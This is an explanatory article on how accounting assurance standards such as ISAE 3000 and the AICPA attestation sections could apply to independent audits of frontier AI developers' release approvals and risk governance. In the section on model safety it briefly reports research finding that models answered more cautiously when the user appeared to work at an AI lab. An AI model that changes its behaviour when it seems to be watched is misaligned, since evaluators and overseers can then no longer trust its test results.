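# Suitable criteria and the signing of assurance opinions on AI developers

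## What an assurance opinion is and who is asking for one on AI developers

An assurance opinion is a signed written conclusion by an independent accountant or accounting firm about whether something meets a stated benchmark. The auditor's opinion on a company's annual accounts is the best-known example. Accountants also sign opinions on greenhouse gas statements, on whether a borrower has kept the terms of a loan, and on the controls of companies that process other companies' data.

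In 2026 legislators and some heads of AI companies are asking for something similar on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They want an outsider to check how those companies handle severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Under its professional standards, a firm can accept this work only if suitable criteria exist for judging the subject and it expects to find enough evidence. Nobody has yet produced criteria that the profession generally accepts for judging how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

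### The five elements

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) says every assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. We can see how these fit together in a financial audit, and what changes when the subject is AI in a developer's process for approving the release of new models.

The three parties are the practitioner, who does the work and signs; the responsible party, who answers for what is being examined; and the intended users, for whom the practitioner writes. In a financial audit these are the audit firm, the company's management, and the shareholders and lenders. For release approvals the responsible party is the AI developer, and the users might be a regulator, a board, customers or the public. The developer may read the report and also pay for it, but it cannot be the only user.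 ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that a board can, however, be the user of a report on its own management. A developer's directors could therefore commission an opinion on release approvals that nobody outside the company sees.

Accountants distinguish the subject matter, which is what someone measures or evaluates, from the information that the measurement or evaluation produces. In an audit, the subject matter is the company's financial position and the information is the financial statements. Likewise, the approval process is subject matter, and the developer's statement that the process worked all year is information. The practitioner usually gives an opinion on the statement, so a developer that has never evaluated its own process has no statement ready for a firm to check.

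Criteria are the benchmarks an assurance firm judges against, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards for accounts. For release approvals, an obvious candidate is the developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, evaluates and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Suppose the framework requires senior leadership to be satisfied that the remaining risk is acceptable. One firm might accept a signed minute, while another might also want to see the analysis behind it. They could reach opposite conclusions about the same release, and neither would be wrong under the rule as written. Users also need access to the criteria to understand what the opinion means.

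Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more documents may not make up for poor ones. A financial auditor confirms balances with the bank, inspects invoices and recalculates figures. A practitioner who examines release approvals might take the full list of models released in a year, pick some or all of them, look for a dated approval of each, and check that the safety test results existed before the approval.

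The written report comes last and gives a conclusion that the reader can find and understand. That conclusion usually concerns the past. When the subject is a process, the practitioner ordinarily gives a conclusion on the period examined, but not on whether the process will keep working. An opinion on the approvals of 2026 would not cover the first model of 2027, which may well be the one that users worry about.

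### Two families of standards and whom they bind

The international standard for this kind of work is ISAE 3000 (Revised), which the IAASB wrote for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It reaches firms through national bodies. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the international text, allows practitioners to claim compliance only if they have met its requirements. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, issued *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), which is compulsory only for "public interest assurance engagements" that the FRC specifies. Firms may adopt it voluntarily for most other work. Unless the FRC specifies reports on AI developers, or issues a separate standard for them, a London firm would be following ISAE 3000 by choice.

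The American attestation standards come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and carry the prefix AT-C. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes them as building blocks. Section 105 applies to every engagement. The firm also applies the section for the service it has agreed to perform (205 or 206 for an examination, 210 for a review, 215 for agreed-upon procedures). The 300 series adds requirements for particular subjects, such as compliance with laws, but none of its sections deals with AI. The AICPA's standards board proposed a broad revision in February 2026. If the board adopts the revision, it will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, so the first American opinions on AI developers will probably fall under the current standards.

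According to AICPA (2026), these standards govern attestation reports for "nonissuers" (roughly, companies not listed in the United States) and engagements that do not have to follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of listed-company audits. Alphabet and Meta are both listed, so a firm hired by either would first have to establish whose standards applied.

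Many people who audit AI are not accountants. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. A specialist like him may claim compliance with ISAE 3000 if he is competent and actually complies. He must then follow ethical rules at least as demanding as the international code for accountants, as ICAEW's *International framework* points out, and work within a firm that has an equally demanding system of quality control. A specialist who doesn't claim compliance is free to choose his own methods, decide how much evidence is enough, and call the result an audit.

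That does not make his work worse. An evaluator who has spent years testing models may find things that no accounting firm would. But readers learn very little from the word "audit" on the cover. They learn more from a sentence in the report that names the standard the signer followed. Accountants have less freedom to use the word. Under the IAASB's framework, a practitioner whose engagement does not qualify as assurance should not use "assurance", "audit" or "review" in a way that could confuse readers. An accounting firm can bring specialists onto its team and rely on their findings, as long as it alone takes responsibility for the conclusion.

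### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. At the higher level, reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion, for example that the company has complied with a law in all material respects. The AICPA calls this engagement an examination. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) equates its level of assurance with that of a financial statement audit. Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because practitioners test samples, controls fail in ways that tests miss, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

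At the lower level, limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts more risk. The conclusion takes a negative form: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that something is materially wrong. The AICPA calls this a review, and an American review relies mainly on inquiries and on analytical procedures, which check whether figures are consistent with each other. Under the AICPA's proposed revision, inquiries alone are not enough, and a practitioner who cannot use analytical procedures because the subject is not numerical must also perform other procedures. Release approvals offer few figures to compare, so under the revision the practitioner would presumably have to read the approval records, even for limited assurance.

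Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential comfort to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB notes that the consequences of a wrong conclusion may sometimes be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to users. A report on catastrophic risk from AI seems as clear an example as any. A firm also cannot make up for poor criteria by offering only limited assurance, because the IAASB regards criteria that are unsuitable for one level as unsuitable for the other.

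Agreed-upon procedures rank below both. The practitioner performs a list of steps and reports the findings, without giving an opinion or conclusion. The AICPA counts this work as attestation, while the IAASB places it outside assurance, and this difference causes a good deal of confusion.

| What the practitioner does | IAASB term | AICPA term |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a positive opinion after testing the responsible party's own evaluation | Reasonable assurance, attestation engagement | Assertion-based examination (AT-C 205) |
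| Evaluates the subject itself and gives a positive opinion | Reasonable assurance, direct engagement | Direct examination (AT-C 206) |
| Reports whether anything came to its attention | Limited assurance | Review (AT-C 210) |
| Performs listed steps and reports findings | Agreed-upon procedures, not assurance | Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215), a form of attestation |

### Who does the measuring

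The top two rows of the table differ in who applies the criteria. In an assertion-based engagement, the responsible party applies them first. For controls, according to the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, the responsible party evaluates whether its controls are suitably designed and whether they operated effectively, and puts the result in a statement, which the practitioner then tests. A developer might state that throughout 2026 its controls ensured that no model was released without the approvals its framework requires. If a model was released without them, the statement is false and the developer's managers are on record as having made it.

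In a direct engagement there is no such statement. The practitioner compares the approvals with the criteria and reports the result. AICPA (2020) opened this route to American firms with a new standard that no longer requires the responsible party to evaluate itself first. The standard took effect for reports dated on or after June 15, 2022 (EY, 2020). According to MNCPA, the Minnesota society of accountants, the practitioner must be independent of the responsible party in both kinds of engagement.

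A direct engagement could suit an AI developer that has no finished evaluation of its own controls or does not want to sign one. However, American firms cannot use it for any subject that has its own section in the 300 series, which includes compliance attestation. A firm that examines a developer's compliance with a statute under that section would therefore need the developer's own evaluation. A direct engagement also does not solve the problem of missing criteria, because the firm still has to measure against something. If the firm writes the criteria itself, as the IAASB allows in some direct engagements, readers will reasonably ask why they should accept them. A developer cannot turn a direct engagement into another kind afterwards by attaching a statement that accepts responsibility for the firm's measurements.

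### Three questions inside "AI audit"

People use "AI audit" for at least three jobs: checking whether a model is safe, whether the developer governs risk well, and whether the developer followed its stated rules. A single model release can raise all three questions, and the answers can differ.

An opinion on whether a model is safe would be about the model and how it will behave when other people use it. The IAASB's list of possible subjects includes the fitness for purpose of a software package, so the idea is not new to accountants. But an appropriate subject must be capable of consistent measurement, which is difficult with models. In August 2026, Krywko reports, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models' behaviour changed when the tasks stayed the same but the identity presented to the model varied. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more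 cautious when the user was presented as an employee of an AI lab. A test score may therefore depend partly on who the tester appears to be.

Whether the developer governs risk well is a question about frontier risk governance, meaning the roles, rules, decisions and controls by which a company manages severe risks. Accountants have long experience with similar subjects, such as internal controls and the effectiveness of audit committees, but they need a benchmark for "well". The developer's own framework cannot supply it alone, because having rules does not show that the rules are good. The lack of accepted criteria is therefore most serious for this question.

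Whether the developer followed its stated rules is a compliance question, much like whether a borrower kept to its loan terms. The rules serve as the criteria if they are precise enough. A compliance opinion is probably the easiest of these opinions to sign, but it is worth very little if the rules are weak. Even with strong rules, a careful developer can release a model that later does harm nobody tested for. When a company announces that it has "passed an independent audit", the reader has to find out which of these questions the auditor answered.

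### The demand in 2026

Much of the demand is recent. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing down. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, though the company could redact sensitive material. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". No settled standard exists for such an audit. Later in September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, will make audits compulsory.

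## Deciding whether the engagement may be accepted

Before accepting a developer's request for an assurance opinion, a firm must decide whether its standards allow it to do so. It bases this decision only on what it can read in advance and what the developer tells it. Paragraphs 22 to 26 of XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3000 (Revised)* (2014), New Zealand's edition of the international standard with amendments up to June 2025, cover this decision.

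Suppose a developer asks for reasonable assurance only that it released no model in 2026 without the approvals its frontier safety framework requires. A practitioner might have to decline even this narrow request for any of several reasons.

### Ethics and competence

Under paragraph 22, the firm must have no reason to believe that it will breach its ethical requirements, including independence. The code of ethics behind the standard groups threats to these requirements under self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A firm that helped to design the developer's release controls would be reviewing its own work. A firm that sells consulting services built on the developer's models has a commercial reason to please the developer. In each case the firm must remove the threat, reduce it to an acceptable level or give up the engagement. MNCPA adds that American firms must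 also be independent of whoever engages them, if that is someone other than the responsible party. If an insurer hired a firm to examine a developer it covers, the firm would have to be independent of both.

The people who do the work must together have the skills and time for it, and the partner who leads them must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Specialists can supply only some of the missing expertise. PCAOB's *Attest Engagements*, the attestation standard of the US regulator of listed-company audits, requires the practitioner to know enough to explain the objectives to the specialist and to judge afterwards whether the work met them. A partner who cannot tell whether a biologist tested for the relevant danger lacks that knowledge. The firm may also want to check a specialist's competence and objectivity before it accepts the engagement, especially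 if the best available person used to work for the developer.

The firm and the client must also agree on the terms, including what the firm will report. If the developer expects a certificate that its models are safe, but the firm plans to give an opinion on approvals, they have not yet agreed on the terms.

### The preconditions

Paragraph 24 contains the preconditions. The firm first establishes who is responsible for the release process, preferably from a written acknowledgement, though a law or contract may be enough. If the process belongs to one division of a large group, the firm has to work out which managers are both responsible for it and knowledgeable about it. Whoever makes the statement must also have a reasonable basis for it other than the firm's coming examination. A developer that keeps its approvals in scattered chat threads may sincerely believe its statement but lack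 that basis.

The subject matter must be identifiable, and different people must be able to evaluate it consistently and find evidence about it. Past approvals meet these requirements easily, because somebody either gave them or did not. "How the developer manages catastrophic risk" meets them less easily, because much of it is qualitative and some of it concerns the future. A firm can measure it less precisely and will find less persuasive evidence. These limits do not rule the subject out, but the firm has to take them into account.

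A firm asked to examine only part of a subject should also consider what the client has left out. XRB gives the example of an organisation that wants assurance on its successful environmental programmes. The practitioner may need to ask whether the organisation is leaving out more significant programmes with worse results. Similarly, an AI developer might ask the firm to examine its public releases but not the models that only its own staff use. If those internal models are more capable, the firm should ask why they were excluded.

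The firm must next check that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users have access to them. A framework on the developer's website meets the access condition. But if the approvals depend on a confidential annex of risk thresholds, the public could not understand an opinion on those approvals. A regulator that had read the annex could, so the firm might accept the work for the regulator alone and restrict the report's use.

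The criteria do not have to come from a law or a standard-setter. An industry group may have written them, a scholar may have published them in a journal, or the developer may have designed them for this one engagement. The firm may then have to do more work to check that they are suitable. The lack of generally accepted criteria for frontier risk governance therefore does not by itself oblige a firm to refuse the engagement, but the firm cannot presume that any criteria the developer offers are suitable. In a 2025 paper, the AICPA and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, named the lack of criteria as a main obstacle to assurance on AI.

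The firm must also expect to obtain the evidence it needs. Evidence may be missing because the developer deleted it under its document retention policy, or because the firm was appointed too late to gather it. For example, a firm appointed in December cannot observe an approval meeting held in March. Before accepting, the firm can ask the developer to agree to give it access to all relevant information, further information on request, and unrestricted access to the staff it wants to question.

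Under paragraph 26, the firm must not accept the engagement if the engaging party limits the scope so much that the firm believes it would be unable to give a conclusion, unless a law requires it to accept. For example, if the developer will not show anyone its tests for biological weapons risk, the firm might still be able to give an opinion on whether an executive signed each release, but not on whether the executive had seen satisfactory test results before signing. The firm should say so before anyone signs a contract.

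The conclusion must go into a written report, which excludes a private briefing to the chief executive or a badge for the developer's website.

The last condition is that the engagement has a rational purpose, which may be one of the harder ones to meet with AI developers. The firm should consider who chose the criteria, how much room they leave for judgement and bias, which matters the client has excluded, and whether the client wants to attach the firm's name to something inappropriately. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select the criteria. The firm has reason for doubt on nearly all of these points if a developer wrote its own framework, picked which releases to include and plans to quote the opinion in a product launch. A regulator's involvement in choosing the criteria would remove some of these doubts.

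All these judgements are provisional. Paragraph 41 requires the firm to determine again, once it is planning the work, whether the criteria are suitable.

### The American counterpart

The American list is similar because the AICPA based its current standards on the international standard. The Journal of Accountancy describes ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the foundation of AT-C sections 105, 205 and 210, which replaced the older "AT" sections for reports dated on or after May 1, 2017. Section 105 contains the preconditions. A study card for exam candidates, CPA Exam Coach's *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x*, condenses them to six.

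| What must hold | ISAE 3000 | American list, as CPA Exam Coach gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and independence | Paragraph 22(a), a condition of acceptance | Independence is itself a precondition |
| Competence and time | Paragraph 22(b) | Not among the six |
| Suitable roles | Paragraph 24(a) | The responsible party must take responsibility for the subject matter |
| Appropriate subject matter | Paragraph 24(b)(i) | Same |
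| Suitable and available criteria | Paragraph 24(b)(ii) and (iii) | Same |
| Expected access to evidence | Paragraph 24(b)(iv) | Same, for an opinion, a conclusion or findings |
| Written report | Paragraph 24(b)(v) | Same |
| Rational purpose | Paragraph 24(b)(vi) | Not among the six |

A firm with a doubtful case should consult section 105 itself rather than a study card. The gap on competence probably exists only because the rule appears in a different place. The 2016 edition of AICPA's *Attest Engagements*, the older American standard, already required technical training and adequate knowledge of the subject.

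The lack of a rational purpose test could matter more. If an American firm suspected that a developer wanted to use the firm's name for publicity, it would probably have to justify refusing the engagement under its own client acceptance procedures or another precondition.

The word "findings" in the American list covers agreed-upon procedures, so an American firm has to consider the preconditions even when it will not give an opinion. ISAE 3000 does not apply to these procedures.

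### What the 2026 draft would change

The AICPA's standards board wants to revise these sections because they no longer cover all the problems practitioners face. According to the Journal of Accountancy, practitioners often fill the gaps using the standards for financial audits and reviews, and different firms may do so differently. *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (2026), a notice from the Wisconsin institute of accountants (WICPA), includes governance and related controls among the areas in which clients increasingly ask for attestation work.

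The February 2026 draft would add to section 105 the documentation requirements that now appear separately in sections 205 and 210, and would change some common wording. The changes to section 205, on examinations, are more extensive. Practitioners would have to do more to identify where the subject matter might be wrong, including through fraud or breaches of law, and more to evaluate the information they use as evidence. The Journal of Accountancy explains that, for an opinion on controls, they would assess risk in relation to the control's objective. The objective of a release approval is to prevent unapproved models from being released, so a practitioner would look for ways around it, such as staff labeling a release as a minor update.

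Section 210, on reviews, would let a practitioner give a qualified conclusion, or decline to give any conclusion, when evidence is missing. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the practitioner should withdraw, and should issue a report without a conclusion only when withdrawal is not practicable. The board proposed a narrower version of this change in early 2025 but withdrew that draft after including the idea in the new one.

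In some places, the phrase "when practicable" replaces "when possible under applicable law or regulation". The US Government Accountability Office, which writes the auditing standards for American government entities, warns in its comment letter that the new wording may confuse practitioners in government work about when they can withdraw, and asks the board to use the legal phrase throughout (GAO, 2026). The GAO seems right about audits required by statute. A firm that wants to leave such an audit needs to know whether the law lets it, and "practicable" also leaves room to argue about cost and convenience.

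Comments on the proposed standard closed on June 30, 2026. WICPA's March notice gave 2027 as the year of adoption, after revisions and further deliberation by the board. The proposed effective date of June 15, 2029 depends on the standard being final by June 30, 2027, and the GAO has no significant objection to the effective date if that condition is met. A firm could adopt a revised section 205 or 210 before the effective date, but only together with the revised section 105.

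None of the changes that the Journal of Accountancy highlights would relax the need for suitable criteria. Unless somebody produces better criteria by then, an American firm asked for an opinion on frontier risk governance in 2030 will have the same difficulty as one asked today.

### When a precondition fails before acceptance

A firm that finds a precondition missing must first discuss it with the engaging party. The developer can easily repair some failures, for example by publishing a document that users need, giving the firm access to more staff, or replacing a vague rule with a precise one. If the developer cannot or will not make the changes, paragraph 25 of ISAE 3000 forbids the firm from accepting the work as an assurance engagement. If a law requires the firm to accept anyway, the firm cannot state in its report that the engagement followed ISAE 3000.

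Paragraph A36 also provides that, if suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the firm can give assurance on that aspect in its own right. For example, a framework might require that a named executive approve every release in writing after receiving the safety test results, and that the remaining risk be "acceptable". A firm can check the approvals against dated records, but it cannot check the risk requirement until someone defines "acceptable". It could therefore accept an engagement on the approvals alone and state in its report that it reached no conclusion on the level of risk.

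Many of the first opinions on AI developers will probably look like this. A regulator that wants to know whether staff can bypass the executive would learn something from them, but a member of the public who wants to know whether the models were too dangerous to release would not. That reader might easily miss the sentence explaining that the firm did not consider the question. The practitioner is supposed to consider the users' needs before accepting, because a part that does not meet them may not be worth examining by itself.

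### When it fails after acceptance

Firms sometimes discover that the criteria are unsuitable only when they are well into the work. Suppose the developer's framework requires executive approval for any "significant" increase in capability, and the firm accepted the engagement because the developer had a written definition of "significant". Halfway through, the firm learns that each product team has been using its own definition.

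Paragraph 42 requires the firm to discuss this with the developer and to determine whether they can resolve it, whether to continue, and whether and how to mention it in the report. The developer might choose one definition, re-evaluate all of the year's releases and correct its statement. That could work if the definition is fair. If the developer picks the definition that clears every release, the firm has a new problem with neutrality.

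If the criteria turn out to be unsuitable, or the subject matter inappropriate, paragraph 43 requires the firm to consider withdrawing where the law permits it. A firm that stays cannot give a clean opinion. It must give a qualified conclusion, which accepts the statement except for a specified matter; an adverse conclusion, which rejects the statement; or a disclaimer, which gives no conclusion.

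If the flaw is likely to mislead users, the firm gives a qualified or an adverse conclusion, depending on how far the flaw spreads. Otherwise it gives a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer, on the same basis. XRB says, for instance, that an adverse conclusion would be appropriate if the criteria produce biased information and the bias is material and pervasive. If the product teams in the example had defined "significant" so narrowly that almost nothing needed approval, the developer's statement might be true under those definitions but still seriously misleading.

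Missing evidence has a similar result. Under the British text, which the FRC took from the international one, a firm that cannot obtain the assurance it promised must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw from the engagement if a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the users. Lack of evidence is not a valid reason to switch to limited assurance.

A developer therefore has good reason to settle doubtful criteria before it engages a firm. A firm that declines at the start has to discuss its reasons only with the engaging party, but one that later finds a flaw in the criteria may issue a report that rejects the developer's statement.

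### Why the rule exists

The rule was the third general standard in AT section 101, the AICPA's earlier attestation standard. A practitioner could perform the engagement only with reason to believe that the subject was "capable of evaluation against criteria that are suitable and available to users". The AICPA later reworded the rule to say that the practitioner "must have reason to believe" this, but kept the substance. The PCAOB's standards retain the earlier wording, which matters for any developer whose engagement falls under them.

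AT 101 also states that criteria should be precise enough that competent people using them would ordinarily obtain materially similar measurements. The measurements need not match perfectly, since evaluations often require considerable judgement. But practitioners should not perform an engagement when the criteria are too subjective or vague to produce that similarity. Like the IAASB, AT 101 does not allow them to perform a review instead when the criteria are too vague for an examination.

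The IAASB's reason is that a conclusion reached without suitable criteria is open to individual interpretation. If an opinion says that a developer's management of catastrophic risk is "adequate", the partner who signs it may mean that the developer does as much as its competitors. A legislator may take it to mean that the danger is small, and an engineer at the company may think it refers to the testing. Without suitable criteria, none of them can show that the others are mistaken.

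One objection is that the rule mainly protects accounting firms, because it gives them a respectable reason to avoid the questions that carry the most liability while the public goes without an opinion on the risk that worries it most. This objection has some merit. A firm that refuses an engagement loses a fee but avoids a possible lawsuit. It does not have to announce its refusal, so the developer can quietly approach another firm, or a specialist who does not claim to comply with any standard.

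The rule requiring suitable criteria protects readers from opinions that nobody could check. Without it, a firm could write that a developer's risk management was "strong" and collect its fee. If a disaster followed and critics called the opinion wrong, the firm could reply that the developer had been strong in the sense it had in mind, and nobody could prove otherwise without a benchmark. When there are criteria, a second firm can repeat the evaluation and show where the first one went wrong.

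Other parts of the rule suggest that its main purpose is to protect users rather than firms. It requires that users have the criteria, which helps only the users because the practitioner already has them. Criteria that a developer designs for one engagement are also unsuitable if they would lead to a report that misleads the intended users, even if the engagement letter clearly limits the firm's liability.

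ISAE 3000 does not require criteria to come from an official body, and it allows a firm to accept the part of a subject that it can judge. A firm that refuses all work on AI developers because no standard-setter has published criteria for them is therefore applying a stricter test than the standard does. The firm may have sound commercial reasons for refusing, but it should not claim that professional standards forbid the work.

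## Testing whether criteria are suitable

A firm willing to examine part of a developer's risk governance must still test whether the criteria for that part are suitable. It can do much of this by reading the developer's framework sentence by sentence. ISAE 3000 lists five qualities to look for, and the American standards list four.

### The five qualities

Paragraph A45 of ISAE 3000 (Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition) defines each quality. The governance sentences that illustrate the qualities here are invented.

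Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The practitioner therefore asks who will read the report and what they might do differently afterwards. The criterion "The safety committee meets at least once a month" is not relevant to a regulator deciding whether to inspect the developer, because a committee can meet every month without discussing a single release. A developer may offer this criterion because it is easy to check.

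Criteria are complete if they do not leave out factors that could reasonably affect the users' decisions. A developer could follow the rule "Before release, the developer tests every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon" and still release a model the day after an alarming result. The practitioner can look for such gaps by asking what a reckless developer could do without breaking the rule. Completeness is a quality of the whole set of criteria, so another criterion may fill the gap, for example by specifying which results block a release. Where relevant, the set should also cover presentation and disclosure, such as whether the developer's statement has to list the releases that broke the rules.

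Reliable criteria allow different competent teams, given the same records in similar circumstances, to reach reasonably consistent results. "Safeguards must be adequate" fails this test because each team has to decide for itself what "adequate" means. Under paragraph A46, "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria, and neither are judgements of an individual's experiences. The second exclusion seems to cover a rule such as "the head of safety was comfortable with the release". A practitioner could confirm that she said so, but could not check her comfort against anything.

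Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias. A criterion can be reliable and still be biased. For example, two audit teams would always reach the same answer using the criterion "A model is ready for release if it passes the tests that the product team selects", but the product team wants to ship the model and can leave out the hard tests. The practitioner therefore asks whether the wording of a criterion, or any choice it leaves to the developer, biases the result towards a pass.

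The last quality, understandability, depends on the reader. Suppose the statement "No released model presented a critical risk" relies on the developer's glossary, which defines a critical risk as one that could kill more than 10,000 people. Many members of the public would think the statement also excluded much smaller disasters, while a regulator who had studied the glossary would not. The practitioner has to consider what the intended users will take the words to mean.

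*AT Section 101*, the older text that the PCAOB still uses, lists the four American qualities. *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* (Colby, 2020) gives the same four for the period after the AICPA replaced that text. These four match the international qualities fairly closely.

| ISAE 3000 | American standards | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | ISAE 3000 refers to the users' decisions, the American text to the subject matter |
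| Completeness | Completeness | ISAE 3000 covers omissions that could affect users' decisions, the American text those that would alter the conclusion |
| Reliability | Measurability | Little; both require reasonably consistent results |
| Neutrality | Objectivity | Little; both require freedom from bias |
| Understandability | No direct match | The American text restricts the report to people who understand the criteria |

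The difference on relevance could matter for AI developers. The monthly committee meeting is relevant to the subject of risk governance, so it might meet the American wording even though it would not help the regulator decide anything. The PCAOB illustrates understandability with the payment terms in a lease, which outsiders would probably misread. A report that uses those terms as criteria should therefore go only to the parties who agreed to them or who understand them well enough.

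Criteria that are suitable for one engagement may be unsuitable for another. ISAE 3000 notes that criteria for reporting to a government or regulator may not suit a broader group of users. A firm that has tested a developer's framework for a confidential report to a regulator therefore has to test it again before using it for a public report.

### Measuring reliability: an invented example

Reliability is the only quality a firm can measure with a simple trial. Suppose it asks two teams to judge the same 20 release decisions separately, using the same records. They first apply the criterion "safeguards were adequate" and then the criterion "the named officer signed the completed evaluation before release". All the numbers below are invented.

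| | "Safeguards were adequate" | "The named officer signed the completed evaluation before release" |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams say met | 7 | 13 |
| Both teams say not met | 5 | 6 |
| Only the first team says met | 5 | 1 |
| Only the second team says met | 3 | 0 |
| Agreement | 60% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 56% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | about 0.89 |

Agreement of 60% may sound tolerable, but two teams that tossed coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that the teams could have reached:

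kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the teams did no better than chance.

Under the first criterion, the first team says "met" on 12 of the 20 releases (60%) and the second team on 10 (50%). If their answers were independent, both would say "met" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of releases and "not met" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for 50% agreement by chance. They agree on 60%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. The developer's result would depend heavily on which team it hired.

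Under the second criterion, the first team says "met" on 14 releases and the second on 13. Chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.89. The one disagreement might concern an evaluation the officer signed while an appendix was still missing. The developer could prevent such disputes by defining "completed".

The standards set no numerical threshold for reasonable consistency. The PCAOB text allows for the nature of the subject, since forecasts and other soft information have a wider range of reasonable answers than, say, the past return on an investment portfolio. A firm that ran a trial and got a kappa of 0.6 would have to decide whether that was good enough.

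The firm would also need to examine what produced the kappa value. Suppose that both teams passed the same 18 releases, and that each team failed a different one of the remaining two. They would agree on 90% of the releases, yet kappa would be about −0.05, because chance agreement is very high when nearly everything passes. With only 20 releases, a few changed answers can also change kappa substantially. Two teams from one firm may also agree because they share training and habits, whereas ISAE 3000 is concerned with different practitioners. The firm would probably learn more from the releases on which the teams disagreed, and their reasons, than from kappa.

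The signature criterion is much more reliable, but it is less relevant to what most readers want to know, because an officer can sign a completed evaluation that shows serious danger. ISAE 3000 leaves the relative importance of the qualities to professional judgement, but it still requires all five. The developer could instead try to make "adequate" measurable, for example by requiring that safeguards block a stated share of a stated set of attacks in tests run by people outside the product team. Two audit teams could each check that, but somebody would still have to explain why the stated share was high enough.

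### Who wrote the criteria

How much testing the firm has to do depends a good deal on who wrote the criteria. ISAE 3000 lets a firm presume that criteria are suitable if they are "established", meaning that a law prescribes them, or that a recognised body of experts issued them after a transparent process and they are relevant to what the users need to know. Under the similar American rule, criteria are ordinarily suitable if they come from expert groups that follow due process, which includes publishing a draft for public comment. Criteria from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated are suitable by definition. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA specifically acknowledged in its standards that the COSO criteria, which companies use to evaluate internal control over financial reporting, are suitable.

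A public process lets critics point out vague or biased wording before anyone relies on it, so the firm has less reason to repeat the whole test. But the criteria are presumed suitable only if nothing indicates otherwise. If a statute required developers to take "appropriate" precautions without further detail, two teams would probably disagree about "appropriate" as often as about "adequate", and the firm could not ignore this just because a legislature chose the word.

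Criteria that a group of companies develops without a transparent process are not presumed suitable. If the leading AI developers agreed on release criteria in private meetings, the firm would have to test for itself whether those criteria were suitable, even if the participants knew more about the subject than anyone else.

The same applies to a framework that a developer writes for itself. ICAEW says that the practitioner considers whether such criteria are "fit for the purpose" of the engagement, and may consult the responsible party and, where appropriate, the users before going ahead. Under ISAE 3000, it is desirable for the users or the engaging party to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. A regulator or an insurer can give this acknowledgement, but the public cannot. An acknowledgement from the developer that commissioned the report is worth much less. If the users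 have not given one, the firm may have to test the criteria more thoroughly and tell readers more about them.

Neither standard specifies exactly what the additional testing should include. A sensible firm might compare the framework with earlier versions to see whether the developer relaxed a rule shortly before the period under examination. It might also apply the criteria to a few releases that outside experts criticised. If every release passes comfortably, the firm should find out whether the critics were wrong or the criteria are too easy to meet.

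Users can agree on special criteria even when established ones exist. ISAE 3000 gives the example of a group that develops more detailed internal control criteria for its needs in prudential supervision, the oversight of the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The report must then alert readers that the criteria serve a special purpose and that the information may not suit other purposes. It may also state that the criteria do not come from a law or a recognised expert body. A reader of a report on an AI developer should look for these two statements, since they give a quick idea of where the criteria came from.

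### Giving users the criteria

Under ISAE 3000, the criteria can reach users through publication, the developer's own statement, the practitioner's report or general understanding. General understanding covers criteria such as measuring time in hours and minutes. Few terms in AI risk are that familiar, and even "release" might mean a public launch, a trial with a few customers or use by the developer's own staff.

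The simplest way to make criteria available to readers is to publish them on a website, but developers revise their frameworks. If a developer rewrites its rules in September and replaces the old page, a reader of an opinion on the first half of the year will find the wrong criteria. The assurance firm can avoid this by naming the version and reproducing the relevant rules in its report.

Some criteria may be available only to certain people, such as the members of an industry association. The international standard, ISAE 3000, requires the report to alert readers to this limit and lets the practitioner consider stating that the report is intended solely for specific users. Under the slightly stricter American text from the PCAOB, the practitioner should restrict the report to the parties who have access to the criteria.

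This creates a problem for developers whose criteria contain sensitive details, such as the exact tasks in a test for biological weapons risk, because publishing them might help people who want to build such weapons. A summary could solve the problem if it still lets users understand how the developer measured the result. The summary "The model failed at least 90% of the tasks in a confidential test" would not be enough, because users would not know how difficult the tasks were.

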